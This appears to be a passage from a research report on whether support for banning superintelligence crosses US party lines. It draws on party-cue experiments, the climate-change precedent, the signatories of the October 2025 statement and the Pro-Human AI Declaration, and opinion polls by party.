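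In the second study, 54 liberal students read a welfare plan either without party information or with a party cue that clashed with its content. Without cues, they rated the generous plan higher than the stringent one, 4.75 to 3.31. With cues, they rated the stringent plan 5.00 if Democrats supported it and the generous plan 3.20 if Republicans did. The cues had just as much influence on students who said they knew a lot about welfare. A third study, with 31 conservative students, found the same effect in reverse. Students who saw the cues reported reading as carefully as the others and remembered about as many details, so they were not simply skipping the content and copying their party.

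In the fourth study, Cohen found that the party cue changed the facts that students assumed about a policy and the moral values they associated with it. This matters for the explanation based on a shared goal, because Republicans who heard that their party opposed a ban might come to think both that superintelligence was less dangerous and that a ban was a bad remedy.

Cohen's samples were small and unusual. The first study had 72 usable answers across eight combinations, an average of nine students each, and all the students were committed partisans. The quoted politicians also gave reasons, which might have persuaded some students on their merits. Cohen checked this with 29 more liberals, who saw only the percentages. Learning that Democrats opposed the generous plan lowered their rating of it by 1.13 points, compared with 1.55 points in the second study, where the article included quotations.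 Most of the effect therefore seems to come from the party cue itself.

Cohen unexpectedly found that students of both ideologies rated a plan more highly when its supporters seemed to be taking a position unusual for their party, such as Republicans who favoured generous welfare. The effect was clear for Republicans and only marginal for Democrats. A Republican who asks the government to prohibit a technology, as Bannon did with his signature, is also taking an unusual position, and may therefore be more persuasive than a Democrat would be.

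Barber and Pope, in *Does Party Trump Ideology?* (2019), tested party loyalty outside the university. They used issues on which Trump had taken both sides, including abortion, guns, health care and the minimum wage. According to BYU News' *Does political party trump ideology?*, a summary from their university, they divided a representative sample of 1,300 Americans into three groups. A control group answered questions with no mention of Trump. The other two groups were first told that Trump supported the policy, which was liberal for one group and conservative for the other. For instance, a respondent might read that Trump favoured a minimum wage of more than $10 an hour.

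Many people moved towards Trump's position, whether it was liberal or conservative. Strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics were the most likely to do so. Barber and Pope concluded that many Americans are more loyal to their party than to any ideology. It follows that Republican voters have no fixed view of a ban, and their support would probably rise if Trump endorsed one.

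Zaller expected attentive people to divide first, whereas Barber and Pope found that people with little knowledge changed their views most. Both can be right, because an experimenter reads the cue to everybody, while in ordinary life only people who follow politics hear most of what politicians say. If a president's attack on a ban reached everyone, the least informed voters might change their views most.

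### When people ignore the cue

People do not always follow party cues. James Druckman, Erik Peterson and Rune Slothuus (2013) asked people about drilling for oil and about the DREAM Act, a bill on young immigrants. Participants moved towards their party's position, and judged arguments accordingly, only when the researchers presented the parties as polarised, according to the summary in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026). News stories about the October 2025 statement instead emphasised the unlikely alliance behind it, so their readers may have judged the case for a ban more on its merits than they would have after a party-line fight.

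*Does Issue Importance Attenuate Partisan Cue-Taking?*, a follow-up to Barber and Pope, found that people also resisted party cues against their own ideology on issues that mattered to them. Cohen had expected cues to work best when a policy was ambiguous and people considered their party's opinion of it relevant. A ban on superintelligence is certainly ambiguous enough, but it is less certain that voters in 2025 considered their party's opinion relevant, because few of them had any reason to think of superintelligence as a partisan issue.

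Information may also make people rely less on their party, although the results conflict. NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) reports that Ryan McKay and a colleague found this effect when people had clear information about a policy, while encouraging them to think harder made no measurable difference. Cohen's students had plenty of information and still followed their party, but they were among the most committed partisans on campus, so McKay's result may be a better guide to ordinary voters.

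*Explaining Partisan Polarization in Vaccine Attitudes*, a 2026 preprint, found that reading a correction made people less worried about vaccines only if it came from someone in their own party, with similar effects for Democrats and Republicans. By analogy, a warning about superintelligence from Bannon might reach Republicans who would dismiss the same words from Rice, which gives organisers a practical reason to want both names. The analogy is loose because the preprint is about correcting false claims, and nobody can yet check claims about superintelligence in the same way.

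### Experiments that involve AI

No published experiment appears to test how party cues affect support for a ban on superintelligence. Three projects are similar enough to be useful, but participants in them are not told that a party supports or opposes such a ban.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank. They included extra respondents from five Republican states (Florida, Kentucky, Louisiana, Tennessee and Utah) and from Michigan, which they class as competitive. Each respondent considered one candidate for Congress, whose party and position on AI the researchers assigned at random. The candidate supported one of three policies:

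- Making AI companies liable for harms to children.
- Limiting the power of states to regulate AI, known as preemption.
- Granting faster permits for power plants that supply AI data centres.

Respondents said whether a candidate's position made them more or less likely to vote for that candidate. Supporting liability helped candidates of either party with their own base. Republicans in the national sample were roughly neutral about preemption, which their party's leadership had been trying to pass, but Republicans in the six states were more negative. In Michigan and Louisiana, many Republicans said they would turn against a candidate who supported it.

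This is the best experimental evidence for the fourth explanation, because it shows Republican voters disagreeing with Republican leaders about AI companies. It is weaker evidence against the first, because the researchers did not tell respondents what Trump or the party's leaders thought, and voters who opposed preemption may not have known. Toscano and Stone advise readers to treat reports of vote-switching cautiously. Their institute has campaigned against preemption, but they say they worded the questions neutrally, and some respondents complained that the survey favoured the AI industry.

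*Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024) describes an experiment that measured support for a policy much closer to a ban on superintelligence. Some participants read about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates, and others read about the same conduct by Republicans. The researchers then asked whether the world should immediately stop developing, training and using powerful AI, and forbid it for the time being. Among 1,477 respondents who rated Republicans far above Democrats, about 41% agreed, although this policy would also prohibit existing systems. Because participants read that a party had misused AI, not that it wanted to ban it, the experiment cannot show whether voters would follow their party on a moratorium.

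A newer experiment, *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, runs from August to 1 November 2026. Participants reflect on one aspect of their identity, such as their economic position, before dividing $100 between four organisations that address different consequences of AI. The experiment may show whether the way people think of themselves changes which harms of AI worry them, but it will not show the effect of statements by party leaders.

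Researchers could run a cheap, direct test by showing all participants the October 2025 statement, then telling one group nothing more, another that Republican leaders oppose it, and a third that Republicans are split, with Bannon in favour and Sacks's allies against. They would have to ask separately about the ban and about the fear of losing control. The third group would be the most informative, because neither Cohen's experiment nor Barber and Pope's shows how voters respond when their own side gives conflicting messages. Cohen's reports presented each party as almost unanimous, and each of Barber and Pope's respondents saw only one Trump position per question.

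### How climate change came to divide the parties

Experiments last a few minutes, but opinions about a real issue form over years. American opinion on climate change shows how a small partisan gap can grow once leaders divide. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to act against the greenhouse effect. Opposition to climate policy was also bipartisan for a time. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or put no limits on developing countries.

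In autumn 1997, Bill Clinton's administration began a public campaign for action on global warming, and in December it agreed to the Kyoto Protocol, which limited rich countries' emissions. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after the campaign. Overall opinion barely changed, but strong Democrats moved towards the administration's view and strong Republicans moved away from it.

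Over the following decade the gap grew much larger. In the late 1990s, about half of each party's supporters told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 about three quarters of Democrats and four in ten Republicans said so, as Riley Dunlap and Aaron McCright reported that year. By then George W. Bush had rejected the Kyoto Protocol, and Al Gore, the Democrat he defeated in 2000, had become the best-known campaigner for action on climate. In 2009 only eight House Republicans voted for a bill to cap emissions.

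Later work by McCright and Dunlap supports Zaller's account. They found that the gap was widest among people with more education and those who said they understood the subject well, as one would expect if attentive people pick up cues first. Cues could also come from the opposing party. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula compared news coverage with polls and found that Republicans' doubts tended to follow statements by Democratic politicians. A ban on superintelligence could therefore lose Republican voters because Democratic leaders supported it, even if Republican leaders said little.

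Climate change fits the shared-goal explanation less well. Nobody wants a dangerously hot planet, just as nobody wants to lose control of machines, so by Stokes's definition supporters of both parties should have stayed equally worried. Instead, they came to disagree about whether the planet was warming at all. Oil companies had critics in both parties, but distrust of large companies did not keep Republicans and Democrats in agreement either.

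### Where the comparison may fail

Climate policy imposes costs on nearly every household through fuel and electricity prices, and the costs are especially high in regions that produce coal and oil, many of which vote Republican. A ban on superintelligence would at first cost a handful of companies and their investors, so fewer voters would have a personal reason to oppose it. The MIRI agreement would spread the costs further, however, by restricting chips and research.

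AI also affects people's lives more directly than carbon dioxide does. Someone who uses a chatbot every day, or worries about losing a job to AI, may form an opinion without waiting for a politician. The follow-up to Barber and Pope suggests that voters will resist their leaders' cues more if AI becomes important to them. But experience with today's systems may not tell them much about superintelligence, which they cannot observe, so they may still rely on their leaders when judging it.

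Republicans who favour a ban have prominent advocates on the populist right, which Republicans who worried about the climate largely lacked by 2009. This difference may be temporary, because a party can be divided on an issue for years before one side wins. John McCain sponsored a bill to cap emissions in 2003 and campaigned on the idea as the Republican presidential candidate in 2008.

Climate change may also be an unrepresentative example, because it is famous for how far apart the parties ended up. An issue on which leaders briefly disagreed and voters took no notice would attract much less research, so this one case shows that a late split can happen, but not how often.

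Timing is perhaps the largest uncertainty. AI is developing much faster than the climate is changing, and a serious incident could force leaders to take sides within weeks. But if opinion moved as slowly as it did on climate, a narrow gap between the parties one year after the October 2025 statement would be weak evidence about the long run. Gallup's climate question still showed almost no difference between the parties shortly after Kyoto.

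## Who signed, and what reasons they gave

The four explanations for cross-partisan support differ about people's motives, but the signatories' own words give limited help in choosing between them. Most people who signed the October 2025 statement gave only their names, and the launch press release includes no quotation from Bannon or Rice.

### How the list grew

The Future of Life Institute released the statement on 22 October 2025 with over 700 signatures, and the public could then add theirs. Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* reported more than 1,300 soon after the launch, and the institute claimed over 15,000 by that evening. Turning Point USA, a conservative youth organisation, covered the statement when it had more than 29,000 signatures. The institute's October newsletter was titled *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development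 of Superintelligence*, but its text put the total at almost 65,000.

After that the list nearly stopped growing. By July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* page showed 71,390 signatures, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition run by Ekō, a group that campaigns against large corporations. If all of Ekō's signatures arrived after the newsletter, the institute's own page had gained only about 1,400 since then. So roughly nine in ten signatories signed while the statement was in the news.

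The total is about twice the roughly 33,000 signatures on the institute's 2023 pause letter. Support by party can't be determined from it, because signatories came from many countries and did not have to state a party. The evidence for cross-partisan support comes from a few prominent Americans.

### The political names

When thezvi wrote about the statement, its website showed ten names before the first break in the list. Three were AI scientists and two were businessmen. The other five were Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck from the right, Rice and the former congressman Joe Crowley from the Democratic side, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had served presidents of both parties. The institute probably balanced these five deliberately so that readers would notice the mixture.

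| Signatory | Political side | Best-known role |
|---|---|---|
| Steve Bannon | Populist right | Trump's chief strategist in 2017, now a podcast host |
| Glenn Beck | Conservative | Broadcaster and founder of Blaze Media |
| Johnnie Moore | Early Trump supporter and adviser | Evangelical leader |
| Susan Rice | Democrat | Obama's national security adviser, later Biden's domestic policy chief |
| Jon Wolfsthal | Served under Obama | Senior director at the National Security Council |
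| Joe Crowley | Democrat | Former member of the House from New York |
| Mike Mullen | No declared party | Chairman of the Joint Chiefs under George W. Bush and Obama |
| Mark Beall | No declared party | Former Pentagon official who worked on AI policy |

The newsletter also mentions seven former members of Congress "from both sides of the aisle", presumably including Crowley, but does not name them. It doesn't give the number from each party either, so the split could be as uneven as six to one.

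None of the people in the table held elected office when they signed, and most never had. The one possible exception among prominent Americans is Don Beyer, a Democratic congressman from Virginia, whom thezvi lists among signatories who commented on the statement. Beyer probably welcomed the statement without signing it. In his comment, he urges policymakers to consider the dangers "raised by these leading thinkers", which sounds more like praise from someone outside the group. The newsletter also mentions only former members of Congress, although a sitting member's signature would have been worth advertising.

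The best-known conservative signatories were broadcasters and a pastor, who have large audiences but little say in government, while the best-known Democrats were former officials with credentials and contacts but no comparable following among voters. Neither group could speak for its party's current leaders, so the list is consistent with the explanation that those leaders had not yet taken sides.

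The heads of the largest AI companies did not sign the October 2025 statement. In 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all signed a one-sentence letter from the Center for AI Safety, which called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Unlike the 2025 statement, that letter asked for no particular policy. The 2025 statement's website quoted warnings by Altman, Amodei, Musk, Sacks and Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI, none of whom signed the statement. According to the newsletter, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta did sign.

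### The reasons at the launch

Hardin's press release quotes eleven signatories, but not Bannon, Beck, Rice, Mullen or Crowley. Dastin reported that Bannon and Beck did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment. Bannon and Rice, whose pairing made the news, accepted the same sentence, but it is therefore unclear whether they did so for the same reason.

Among the people who gave reasons, fear of losing control was the reason most clearly shared across party lines, as the shared-goal explanation predicts. Moore, a Trump supporter, objected to "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". Wolfsthal, who had worked for Obama, wrote that until developers know such a technology "cannot escape human control, it must not be unleashed".

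Moore added that superintelligence was "completely unnecessary", because people could get the benefits of AI from tools built for particular purposes. The historian Yuval Noah Harari used the same phrase. Moore and the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt both gave curing diseases as an example of what such tools should do, and the release also recommends "controllable AI tools". They may have used similar language because they had read the same statement, but the institute may also have sent them the same briefing. Either way, the similar wording is weak evidence that left and right arrived at this argument independently.

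**Religion and human dignity.** Moore called the creation of superintelligent machines "immoral" as well as dangerous. Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, warned against a race "without clear and morally informed parameters". Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland and a former UN human rights chief, reached a similar conclusion on secular grounds. She feared for "the very foundations of our common humanity" and wrote of human rights and inequality. Her statement is not evidence of what American Democrats think.

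**National security.** Former officials who signed also feared an uncontrollable system, but not all of them wanted the industry to slow down. Beall (2025) told a House committee in June 2025 that America should dominate AI "through deregulation and acceleration", much as the tech right argues. He also said that the race to superintelligence "cannot be won – only survived" and that the United States might need a treaty. He saw a ban on superintelligence as compatible with beating China at everything short of it. Tristan Harris, a critic of the technology industry who also signed, likewise argued that neither country "wins" by building something it cannot control.

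The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the most direct warning of human extinction, saying that the technology's own developers see a significant chance of it. Beall cited researchers' warnings of extinction and said prudence required people to listen. The other politically connected signatories in the release talked about control or morality instead. Wolfsthal did not want the debate to become a struggle between "so called doomers and optimists", and Bannon later told an audience, "We're not doomers."

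**Jobs and corporate power.** None of the eleven mentioned jobs, although the statement's introductory paragraph lists people becoming economically obsolete as the first harm. Only Gordon-Levitt attacked the companies' business at any length, accusing them of wanting to "groom our kids" and "make zillions of dollars serving ads". Distrust of large companies may have brought left and right together in October 2025, but there is little sign of it in the quotations the institute chose, perhaps because the institute preferred to lead with safety.

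Others on the right made the same complaint. In Blaze Media's *When Bernie Sanders and I agree on AI*, a conservative who had helped Beck write a 2023 book responds to an article by Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. He agrees with Sanders about unaccountable "tech oligarchs" and about forecasts that automation could displace nearly 100 million American jobs in a decade, but suspects they would "quickly diverge on the solutions" because he is reluctant to call for new regulations. Neither he nor Sanders was among the signatories the institute promoted, but the article describes quite accurately what would happen when Sanders and Bannon shared a stage.

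### What the signatories thought they had signed

Russell saw the statement as a requirement for adequate safety measures, "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense." The actor Stephen Fry called superintelligence "a frontier too far" and saw no need to pursue it at all. Kim objected more narrowly to building it in a race and without moral guidance.

Several signatories knew the statement was vague and signed anyway. Nate Soares, the co-author of MIRI's book, would have written a different statement but did not want to quarrel over small differences. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, called it "basically common sense" and added that it was not a detailed policy proposal. thezvi, who also signed, thought that if sceptics were right that superintelligence was more than a few years away, no reasonable version of the policy would affect AI development much in those years.

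### Support for the longer texts

*A Narrow Path* and the MIRI agreement attracted much less visible support from American politicians. No prominent Republican or Democrat appears to have publicly endorsed either text as a whole.

ControlAI won support from sitting legislators, mainly outside the United States, for a statement much shorter than its full plan. It campaigned in Britain, and its *Campaign Statement* for Canada lists Liberal, Conservative and Bloc Québécois MPs who want an international regime to prohibit superintelligence. However, Canadian party lines are a poor guide to American ones.

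The MIRI agreement has no list of supporters to sort by party. The closest thing to an endorsement is the praise for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, whose website carried the earlier draft treaty. Bannon admired the book, and its publisher printed praise from Wolfsthal, Fry and Ben Bernanke, whom George W. Bush chose to run the Federal Reserve and Obama reappointed. These admirers are a small cross-partisan group, but a reader can find the book's warning compelling without accepting the treaty.

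The MIRI agreement depends on cooperation with China, but a year after the book appeared, Bannon wanted all Chinese nationals out of American laboratories. He could reconcile the two positions by arguing that rivals can sign arms treaties, as the United States and the Soviet Union did, but he would have to give up much of what he was demanding.

This pattern fits the prediction that people who agree for different reasons will disagree over details. But the evidence is weak, because the organisations do not seem to have asked many Americans to sign the longer texts, so it is unclear whether those who did not sign refused or were never asked.

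### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

In 2026 the Future of Life Institute tried to build a movement from the list of signatories. In early January about 90 people met at a Marriott hotel in New Orleans, as Nguyen (2026) reports in *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance*. They included church leaders, conservative academics, union representatives, progressive organisers and figures from Trump's movement. They did not learn who else was coming until they entered the room. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, had invited the participants who spoke to Nguyen, after holding a trial meeting in Manhattan.

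The Future of Life Institute also supplied at least part of the first draft of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. An early web version labels the opening "Draft Preamble by FLI". Participants worked on the text in several workshops and ratified it in New Orleans. The least popular point won the approval of 94% of those present, or all but about five people if all 90 voted. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, could not attend but helped with the drafting.

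The institute deliberately invited nobody from the AI industry. It had drawn up a set of principles with the industry's help in 2017, which Altman and Musk endorsed. Emilia Javorsky, one of the institute's directors, told Nguyen that corporate interests tend to take over such meetings through their size and money. Leaving the companies out probably made agreement quicker, and it means the 94% measures consensus among their critics.

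*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), published on 4 March, contains 33 principles. They include an off-switch for powerful systems, no legal personhood for AI, liability for developers, and criminal penalties for executives in certain cases. One principle would prohibit superintelligence until the two conditions in the October 2025 statement are met, with a small change to one of them. Scientists must agree that the work "can be done" safely, rather than that it "will be done" safely. The new condition is easier to meet, because a scientist could accept that superintelligence can be built safely and still doubt that a company in a hurry will do so.

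*This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists the first supporters. The organisations ranged from the Congress of Christian Leaders and the conservative Institute for Family Studies to the teachers' union and the Progressive Democrats of America. The individuals included Ralph Nader, the consumer advocate and former presidential candidate, and five people who had signed the October 2025 statement: Bannon, Beck, Rice, Moore and Kim. These five could easily have drifted away after the first round of publicity, so their decision to support the ban a second time is better evidence of lasting support than silence would have been.

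The list has since grown to 908 individuals and 313 organisations, although the number of people is slightly lower because several names appear more than once. One addition is Suleyman, whom the institute had quoted in October as a non-signatory. Microsoft was by then building its own advanced AI, and his signature shows that a company executive can endorse a set of principles without giving anything up.

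### Shared principles and separate priorities

The declaration's supporters gave fuller and more varied reasons than the October signatories had. Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies accused Silicon Valley and the federal government of a "transhumanist project" to replace human beings and their families. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, which is linked to the largest American union federation, issued a separate statement that supported the "spirit" of the principles and called work essential to human dignity. It then listed eight policies of its own, including collective bargaining, copyright protection and training for workers, but not a ban on superintelligence.

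Sunstein's account of how people can agree without sharing reasons fits this alliance well. A union concerned mostly with employment and a family-policy group concerned mostly with children can both sign a document with 33 principles and push for different ones. The declaration is therefore also a worse measure of support for a ban than the October 2025 statement, because a group could sign the declaration, unlike the statement, for the sake of chatbot labels or child protection.

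Weingarten told Nguyen that the alliance was strategic. Lawmakers could resist a teachers' union that pressed for child safety on its own, she said, but they would be nervous if other unions, religious groups and allies from the opposing side joined in. Joe Allen, who used to report for Bannon's programme, thought the agreement was more than strategic. He compared AI to poison in the water supply, which most people would oppose whatever their party. His view is close to Stokes's idea of a valence issue.

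Allen is a senior fellow at Humans First, an advocacy group that brings some of these people together in local meetings. Its director of conservative coalitions, Amy Kremer, co-founded Women for Trump. According to NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, Sacks called the group "a censorship power play" during one of its events. Kremer's record makes it harder to dismiss the group as a front for Democrats, but a Republican who trusts Sacks might still accept his description.

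In February 2026 the institute also began an advertising campaign, Protect What's Human, aimed directly at voters in Iowa, Kentucky, Maine, Michigan and North Carolina, with a budget of up to $8 million. As a charity, the institute could raise the subject but could not endorse candidates in that year's midterm elections.

### Sanders and Bannon in Washington

On 15 September 2026 the institute held a day-long Pro-Human Assembly in a Washington ballroom. Nearly 300 people attended, according to *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon call for curbs on AI* (2026), an NPR report published by WYSO. Speakers included sitting legislators from both parties, which the institute had not been able to show in October 2025. Scripps News lists the Republicans Marsha Blackburn and Chip Roy, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal, Weingarten, and Salvatore Cordileone, the Catholic archbishop of San Francisco. Speaking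 there did not commit any of them to a ban on superintelligence.

Sanders and Bannon spoke one after the other and made much the same complaint about the industry. Bannon said that Americans would not be "supplicants to the oligarchs anymore", as Curi (2026) reports in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders had been using the word "oligarchs" about AI companies for the past year. In a statement on his planned bill, the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders said that the future of humanity could not be left to a handful of oligarchs. The two men agreed that the companies should not decide how fast AI develops, but they agreed on very little about who should.

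| | Sanders | Bannon |
|---|---|---|
| Who should act | Congress, through a bill with Representative Greg Casar | Trump, through executive action |
| What should happen | A permanent ban on superintelligence and an immediate pause on advanced AI | Tougher limits on the companies, to gain time |
| China | A treaty between Trump and Xi Jinping to pause advanced AI | No chips or technology for China, and no Chinese nationals in American laboratories |
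| The industry's own safety proposals | Too weak, because they are voluntary | A way to create "a moat, a cartel" |

"This is not legislation; this has to be executive action," Bannon said, according to Scripps News. The Hindustan Times describes both men as calling for urgent legislation, but Bannon's own words are better evidence of his position.

The disagreement over China is harder to settle than the one over Congress. A president could issue an order while Congress debated a bill, and the two measures might support each other. On China, Sanders wanted Trump to reach an agreement with Xi when they met the following week, while Bannon wanted to "quarantine" the American AI industry from the Chinese Communist Party immediately, before turning to rules at home. A treaty to pause AI would require inspections or some other exchange of information, which conflicts with Bannon's aim of cutting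 off exchanges of knowledge. Beall's testimony suggests one possible compromise, a treaty that covers only superintelligence and leaves the two countries to compete fiercely in everything else.

Each man's remedy also depended on people who had already rejected it. Trump had called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "HOAX" the day before the assembly, so Bannon would have to change the president's mind. Sanders needed Republican votes in Congress and a treaty negotiated by Trump, but in the same speech he called Trump's ignorance of AI "truly embarrassing". That gave Republicans a reason to hear the ban as an attack on their president, though it may have pleased Sanders's own supporters.

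Stan (2026) reports in *Hit the brakes* that Elizabeth Warren, a Democratic senator, backed a pause on advanced AI the day after the assembly. Support from well-known Democrats helps a ban in the short run, but it could drive Republicans away, as may have happened with climate change. Republicans such as Blackburn and Roy would be better placed to prevent that than Bannon, who holds no office, but they would have to endorse the ban first.

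### What signatures cannot show

Organisers who want a politically mixed list of signatories will invite a politically mixed group. To take invented numbers, suppose the institute had invited 50 prominent Republicans and 10 prominent Democrats, and five from each party had signed. The list would look balanced, although half the Democrats and only a tenth of the Republicans had agreed. Outsiders cannot rule out something like this, because an open letter does not list the people who declined. The institute quoted non-signatories on its website, but the quotations do not show whether anyone had asked those people to sign.

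Nguyen's article originally listed the AFL-CIO, the union federation, as a supporter of the declaration, based on information from the institute. Both the institute and the article had to correct this, because the actual supporter was the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a separate body. An affiliation beside a name can also mislead, since a researcher at OpenAI who signs does not commit OpenAI.

Signing also takes only a minute, and a signatory doesn't have to vote, give money or campaign for anything. But some signatories risk more than others. A researcher who asks governments to prohibit what their own employer is trying to build may be risking a career. Bannon contradicted the advisers of a president he supports three times in eleven months, in front of an audience that largely admires that president. Crowley, who left Congress in 2019, had much less to lose. A sitting Republican who signed and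 then faced primary voters would be taking a bigger risk than any of them, and the institute did not name one among its signatories in October 2025.

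## What opinion polls show by party

Polls are better evidence of how many ordinary Republicans and Democrats want superintelligence prohibited than the Future of Life Institute's statement is. The institute could choose whom to invite to sign, while a pollster who samples the whole public has less control over who agrees. But few pollsters asked about a prohibition. Most asked whether the government should regulate AI, whether companies should pause, or whether AI is moving too fast, and someone can answer yes to all three without wanting a ban.

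### The poll behind the October 2025 statement

Bryson Gillette, a public affairs firm, surveyed 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The institute published a summary of the results, *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), three days before the statement. The main finding was that 64% thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

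The full report, Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), puts the "never" group at 30%, so about 34% must have wanted to wait for proof of safety. Another 16% wanted companies to go ahead, either through normal business processes or as quickly as possible, and the firm classed another 16% as ambiguous.

It is fair to combine the first two groups to measure agreement with the October 2025 statement, since the statement also asks for a ban that could end. But it would be wrong to say that 64% of Americans want superintelligence banned permanently. The answers also don't show who should halt development, and some of the 64% may have wanted companies to hold back voluntarily, without any law.

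In another question in the same survey, the same share, 64%, supported an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe. This included systems that only match human experts. More respondents, 73%, supported "slow, heavily regulated" development. Respondents could support more than one approach, and at least 37% must have supported both. Many who backed a pause might therefore have been content with strict regulation.

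Before answering, respondents read a description of superhuman AI, with examples of what it could do. They also read that Meta and OpenAI intended to build it, and that many researchers thought it could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. The description mentioned "enormous benefits" and "extreme risks", and respondents then rated reasons for and against building it. Of the respondents, 67% considered solving major scientific challenges a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% considered the possible extinction of humanity a good reason not to.

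This preparation probably led to more considered answers than the question alone would have. But the 64% describes people who had just been thinking about extinction, unlike most voters on a typical day. The description was balanced in form, but the claim about months or weeks favours the case for a ban, and respondents saw no opposing forecast.

The report gives no party split for the 64%, saying only that they were ideologically similar to adults overall. The 16% in favour of development leaned Republican (47%), male and young. The 47% is a share of those in favour, not of all Republicans. If, for illustration, Republicans made up 40% of the sample, about 19% of Republicans and 14% of everyone else would have been in favour, a difference of only five points. The ambiguous group leaned Democratic, so Democrats were not uniformly opposed either.

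Bryson Gillette published party figures on other questions, and the results were similar for both parties. Regardless of their own views on superhuman AI, 65% of Democrats and 67% of Republicans expected someone to develop it. Heavily regulated development was the most popular approach in both parties, and an immediate pause was not among the top three in either.

The Future of Life Institute was about to call for a ban and had an obvious interest in the survey's result, so one finding deserves particular caution. Bryson Gillette tested how much respondents knew about what AI can already do, and found that 72% of those with high scores opposed building superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49% of those with low scores. This gap may not show that knowledge makes people cautious, because respondents earned points for saying that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent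 its own shutdown, and worried people may have scored well partly because they were worried. People who rated their own knowledge as advanced, or who used AI daily, were more open than average to unrestricted development.

The institute itself encouraged independent researchers to carry out similar studies. Those who surveyed Americans in 2025 mostly asked about less drastic measures.

### Support for regulation in 2025

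Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025), political scientists at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, polled a nationally representative sample in April 2025. They found that 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly. They had expected a partisan divide, because the parties usually disagree about regulating business, but concluded that there was none. Party made no significant difference once they controlled for age, education, ideology and other characteristics.

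That conclusion slightly understates the partisan difference. Ideology and party are so closely linked in the United States that holding one constant removes much of what people mean by a partisan difference. The raw 12-point gap is the better guide to how a vote might go. But a majority of Republicans still wanted strict regulation, a few months after Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI.

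Gallup found even broader support with softer wording. In a survey for the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank focused on American technological competitiveness, it asked whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 88% of Democrats and 79% of Republicans said yes. The question did not specify any rules, so respondents could imagine ones they liked. The result is more credible than it would be from a group campaigning for regulation, because the think tank had no particular reason to want this answer.

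The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation surveyed 1,202 adults in July and August 2025 for *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Researchers briefed respondents and showed them arguments for and against several proposals, after experts from each side had checked the text. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test before anyone could use them for decisions that affect people's lives, such as hiring or medical treatment. Majorities of 59–69% found the arguments against such rules convincing, including the argument that caution would hurt innovation, but 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats supported the test in the end.

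People can therefore keep supporting regulation after hearing a good argument against it, at least when the argument isn't attributed to a party. In the party-cue experiments, by contrast, participants knew which party was on which side. The Maryland sample also came from opt-in panels of people who had volunteered to take online surveys, and only 7.9% of those invited responded.

Overall support for the test was 79%, lower than in either party, so independents must have supported it less. In the questionnaire from the Program for Public Consultation (2025), 53% of independents had read or heard at least some news about recent developments in AI, compared with 73% of Republicans and 71% of Democrats.

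### Fear of AI and outright opposition to it

The parties were closer still when pollsters asked about worry instead of policy. In June 2025, 51% of Democrats and 50% of Republicans told the Pew Research Center that the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021, so the gap had closed only recently.

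*U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* (Eom, Mackey and colleagues, 2026), from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, reported similar results. Its survey of 2,519 adults ran from 7 to 16 October 2025, just after Bryson Gillette's ended, and found that 49% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans considered AI very or extremely risky for society. The parties differed more on federal funding for AI research, which 54% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans supported, than on industry funding, where the gap was four points. Some of the apparent disagreement about AI may therefore reflect an older disagreement about the federal government.

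In the Wisconsin survey, about 27% agreed that it is wrong to create AI whatever the potential benefits, and 50% disagreed. The published figures do not divide these answers by party. The question covered all AI, including film and music recommendations, so agreeing meant opposing more than superintelligence. The 27% is nonetheless close to Bryson Gillette's 30% for never building superhuman AI, which suggests that unconditional opposition is a minority position, though not a tiny one.

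The Maryland researchers asked about a treaty that was closer to an international ban. It would forbid the development of lethal autonomous weapons, which can fire on targets without human control, and create an international agency to enforce this. Support was 77% among Democrats and 75% among Republicans. One argument respondents read in its favour was that the risk of such weapons getting out of control was too high, which is similar to the main argument against superintelligence. Between 60% and 64% found the arguments against the treaty convincing, including the argument that enemies could gain an advantage, but many of them must have supported it anyway. Total support was 74%, down from 81% in 2024.

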